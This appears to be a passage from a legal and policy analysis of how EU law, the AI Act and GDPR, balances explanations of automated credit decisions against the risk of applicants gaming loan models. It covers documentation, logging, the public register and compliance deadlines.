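Two ride-hailing companies, Uber and Ola, had already tried to keep their methods secret. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers who wanted to know how the companies' systems had judged them. Uber had deactivated some drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Ola had given drivers fraud scores and automatically deducted money from their pay.

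Uber said its staff had reviewed the deactivations, which would have put them outside the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions. The court found that Uber had not shown this review to be much more than symbolic. It also rejected the companies' claim that trade secrets justified their refusal to explain. The drivers were entitled to learn the main factors and their role, so that they could understand and check the decisions.

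Fraud detection is a hard case for disclosure. A driver who knows exactly which pattern of cancelled trips triggers an alert can stop just short of it. But a driver who has lost their income because of a false alert can't contest it without knowing what they are accused of. Telling the driver which trips looked suspicious and why helps them respond, and reveals much less than the full list of alerts and thresholds would.

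Under the ruling on symbolic review, a lender can't avoid explaining its decisions by having an employee click "confirm" on every refusal. That kind of review would also do little for security, because the employee wouldn't notice a manipulated score.

### A letter to the refused applicant

The applicant with the values (0.5, 0.6, 0.4) needs an explanation in ordinary units. Suppose average income is €2,400 a month with a standard deviation of €800, average debt is €12,000 with a standard deviation of €10,000, and the average credit history is eight years with a standard deviation of five. The applicant then earns €2,800 a month, owes €18,000 and has a credit history of ten years. The lender could write:

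> We have refused your loan application. Our computer model scored it using your monthly income (€2,800), your debts (€18,000) and the length of your credit history (10 years). You told us your income, and the credit register gave us the other two figures. Your score was below our minimum, so the system refused the loan automatically. No member of staff reviewed the decision. The main reason was your debts, which lowered your score by more than your income and credit history raised it. The system would have approved the loan if your debts had been €13,000, or if your income had been €3,400 a month, with nothing else changed. If any of these figures is wrong, you can send us proof and we will score your application again. You can also give us your view and ask a member of staff to reconsider the decision.

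This letter should meet both tests. It states which data the lender used, how they affected the result and what would have changed it, as the Court of Justice suggested. It also describes the model's role and the main elements of the decision, as Article 86 requires. A court could still ask for more detail in a particular dispute.

The letter reveals which three features the model uses and whether each one counts for or against the applicant. It also describes two applications that the lender would have approved. It leaves out the exact cut-offs, which are €13,333 for debt and €3,360 for income. With those, anyone who knew the model was linear could work out that debt weighs 1.5 times as much as income, because a change of 0.467 standard deviations in debt has the same effect as a change of 0.7 in income.

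The rounded figures reveal less. Suppose an attacker knows that the lender rounds debts down to the nearest €1,000 and incomes up to the nearest €100. The attacker can then work out that the debt cut-off is between €13,000 and €14,000 and the income cut-off is between €3,300 and €3,400. The ratio of the weights could be from 1.25 to 1.88. The letter doesn't show how much weight credit history has. But a broker who collected letters from many clients could narrow down all of these figures.

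The applicant also learns two lies that would work if the lender believed them. Claiming debts of €13,000 is useless because the lender gets that figure from the credit register. Claiming an income of €3,400 is more dangerous, since the applicant supplies that figure. The lender can send this letter with little risk if it also confirms income. Otherwise it has a security problem that a vaguer letter would only partly hide.

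### What authorities can see

The provider of a high-risk system must write technical documentation that shows the system complies and gives authorities the information they need to check this. The documentation includes the system's design, training data, test results and cybersecurity measures. Small and medium-sized companies can use a simplified form. Authorities can also demand the source code, but only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient.

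This documentation would help an attacker more than anything else the law requires a lender to disclose. If the lender has tested its system properly, the documentation includes the easiest false application to prepare that still gets a loan, and the checks that fail to catch it. A supervisor that holds such documentation for many banks is an attractive target for criminals.

Article 78 is meant to limit this danger. As reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it requires authorities and others involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must secure it, and must delete it when they no longer need it. Springlex's *Article 78 Confidentiality* includes an extra rule for certain systems used by the police and by border, immigration and asylum authorities. If disclosing sensitive information about these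 systems would endanger public or national security, an authority must first consult the deployer and the authority that supplied the information.

More than one authority can see the file, even though it is confidential. An equality body that suspects a lender of discrimination can ask the lender's supervisor under the AI Act for documents it needs for its work. Under the 2026 regulation, the supervisor must provide them without undue delay, and must request them from the lender if necessary. The regulation does not affect any power the equality body already has to ask the lender directly.

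High-risk systems must also log events automatically, which helps with both security and transparency. The archive that exposed the loan officers at the European bank would also have let a refused applicant check whether someone had entered the wrong debt.

CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft standard known as prEN 18229-1, gives more detail on logging. It lists changes in inputs, accuracy, security status and data integrity as examples of events to log, and sets requirements for protecting the logs. Under the draft, logs should let an authority verify that the system was running in line with the version placed on the market. That would help catch a lender that passes an audit with one model and then switches to another, provided the lender can't alter the logs.

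The Act generally requires the lender to keep its logs for at least six months, but a borrower may take years to default, and defaults were part of the evidence against the loan officers. If a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the draft standard requires the provider to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and its cause. A lender would be wise to keep the logs of every scoring at least until the borrower has repaid the loan or defaulted. The draft went out for comment on 28 May 2026, and the standard is listed for publication on 30 May 2027.

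### The public register

Before putting most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III on the market or into service, providers must register them in an EU database. The public entry names the provider and describes the system's purpose, the data it uses and, briefly, how it works. Public authorities must also register the systems they use, but private companies need not. A loan applicant could therefore look up a credit-scoring system without finding out whether their bank uses it.

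The brief description would not help an attacker much, but the instructions for use could. The Act requires the provider to upload those too, including the passage on cybersecurity, so a vendor that tells its customers exactly which false information gets past its loan model would have to tell the public as well. The Act is unclear on whether a vendor may black out such details in the public copy. It is uncertain whether Article 78 protects them, since it covers information that people obtain while carrying out their tasks under the Act, and the register is meant to be public. It is safest to write the instructions assuming that attackers will read them, and to keep the detailed test results in the technical documentation.

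The Act makes an exception for some systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. Their entries go into a secure section that the public can't see, and their providers don't upload instructions for use. This protects investigations and border checks, but it also hides systems whose mistakes can seriously harm people, so outsiders have to rely on the authorities to find the faults.

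If a provider concludes that its system falls under Annex III but poses no significant risk, it must still enter the system in the register. The 2026 regulation removed the requirement to publish a short summary of the reasons for that conclusion, in order to reduce paperwork rather than to improve security. Authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

### The NIST framework

The US standards agency NIST also separates security from transparency. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework lists "secure and resilient", "accountable and transparent" and "explainable and interpretable" as different characteristics of trustworthy AI. It notes that a transparent system is not necessarily secure, but that it is hard to tell whether an opaque system is secure.

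The framework is voluntary. It helps an organisation decide what to measure and who is responsible, and it states that improving one characteristic can weaken another. It doesn't give a refused applicant a right to an explanation or require a vendor to state its product's level of cybersecurity. A lender could use it to organise its work under the AI Act, but would still have to check each legal duty separately.

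### When the duties apply

The 2026 regulation postponed most duties for high-risk systems, as well as the Article 50 marking duty for generators already on the market.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Confidentiality (Article 78) |
| 2 August 2026 | Chatbot notices and other Article 50 duties; on paper, also registration (Article 49) and the right to an explanation (Article 86) |
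| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marks from generators that were already on the market |
| 2 December 2027 | Documentation, logs, instructions and security (Articles 11, 12, 13 and 15) for the uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices |

Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, because the 2026 regulation neither amended nor postponed it. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The more natural reading is that the right has no practical effect before then. The counterargument is that Annex III already lists credit scoring, and that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 if they had wanted to. Until a court decides, a refused applicant should rely on the GDPR, whose right to an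 explanation has applied since 2018.

Many systems will not have to comply even in December 2027. If a high-risk system is on the market or in service before that date, the Act applies only once its design changes significantly. Until then, a vendor can keep selling new copies of the same system without complying. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes, but a private bank has no such deadline.

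This could discourage security improvements. Suppose a bank starts using a loan model in November 2027, then finds that applicants can easily evade it. Replacing it with a more resistant type of model would probably count as a significant change, which would bring the whole system under the Act, while leaving the weakness alone would not. Retraining the same model on new records is less likely to count, but the regulation does not settle the question.

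The regulation's stated reason for the delay is that companies could not prepare properly, because standards and guidance were late and member states were slow to set up their authorities. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the harmonised standards, according to the European Parliament's research service. The European Parliament approved the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and said the postponement would prevent legal uncertainty. Banks welcomed the extra time (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*).

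Some critics who find the Act too demanding were dissatisfied with the changes. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls them "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU only gave itself more time. On this view, companies will face much the same burdens in December 2027 as they would have faced in August 2026.

The delay also leaves the people these systems judge with less protection. For another sixteen months, the Act won't require a vendor to tell a bank how well its loan model resists attack, or require the bank to keep the logs that would reveal tampering. The case for waiting is strongest for Article 15, because testing a model against attackers is difficult without an agreed method. It is weaker for Article 13, because a vendor doesn't need a European standard to write down what it has tested, what it found and which checks the bank should not skip.
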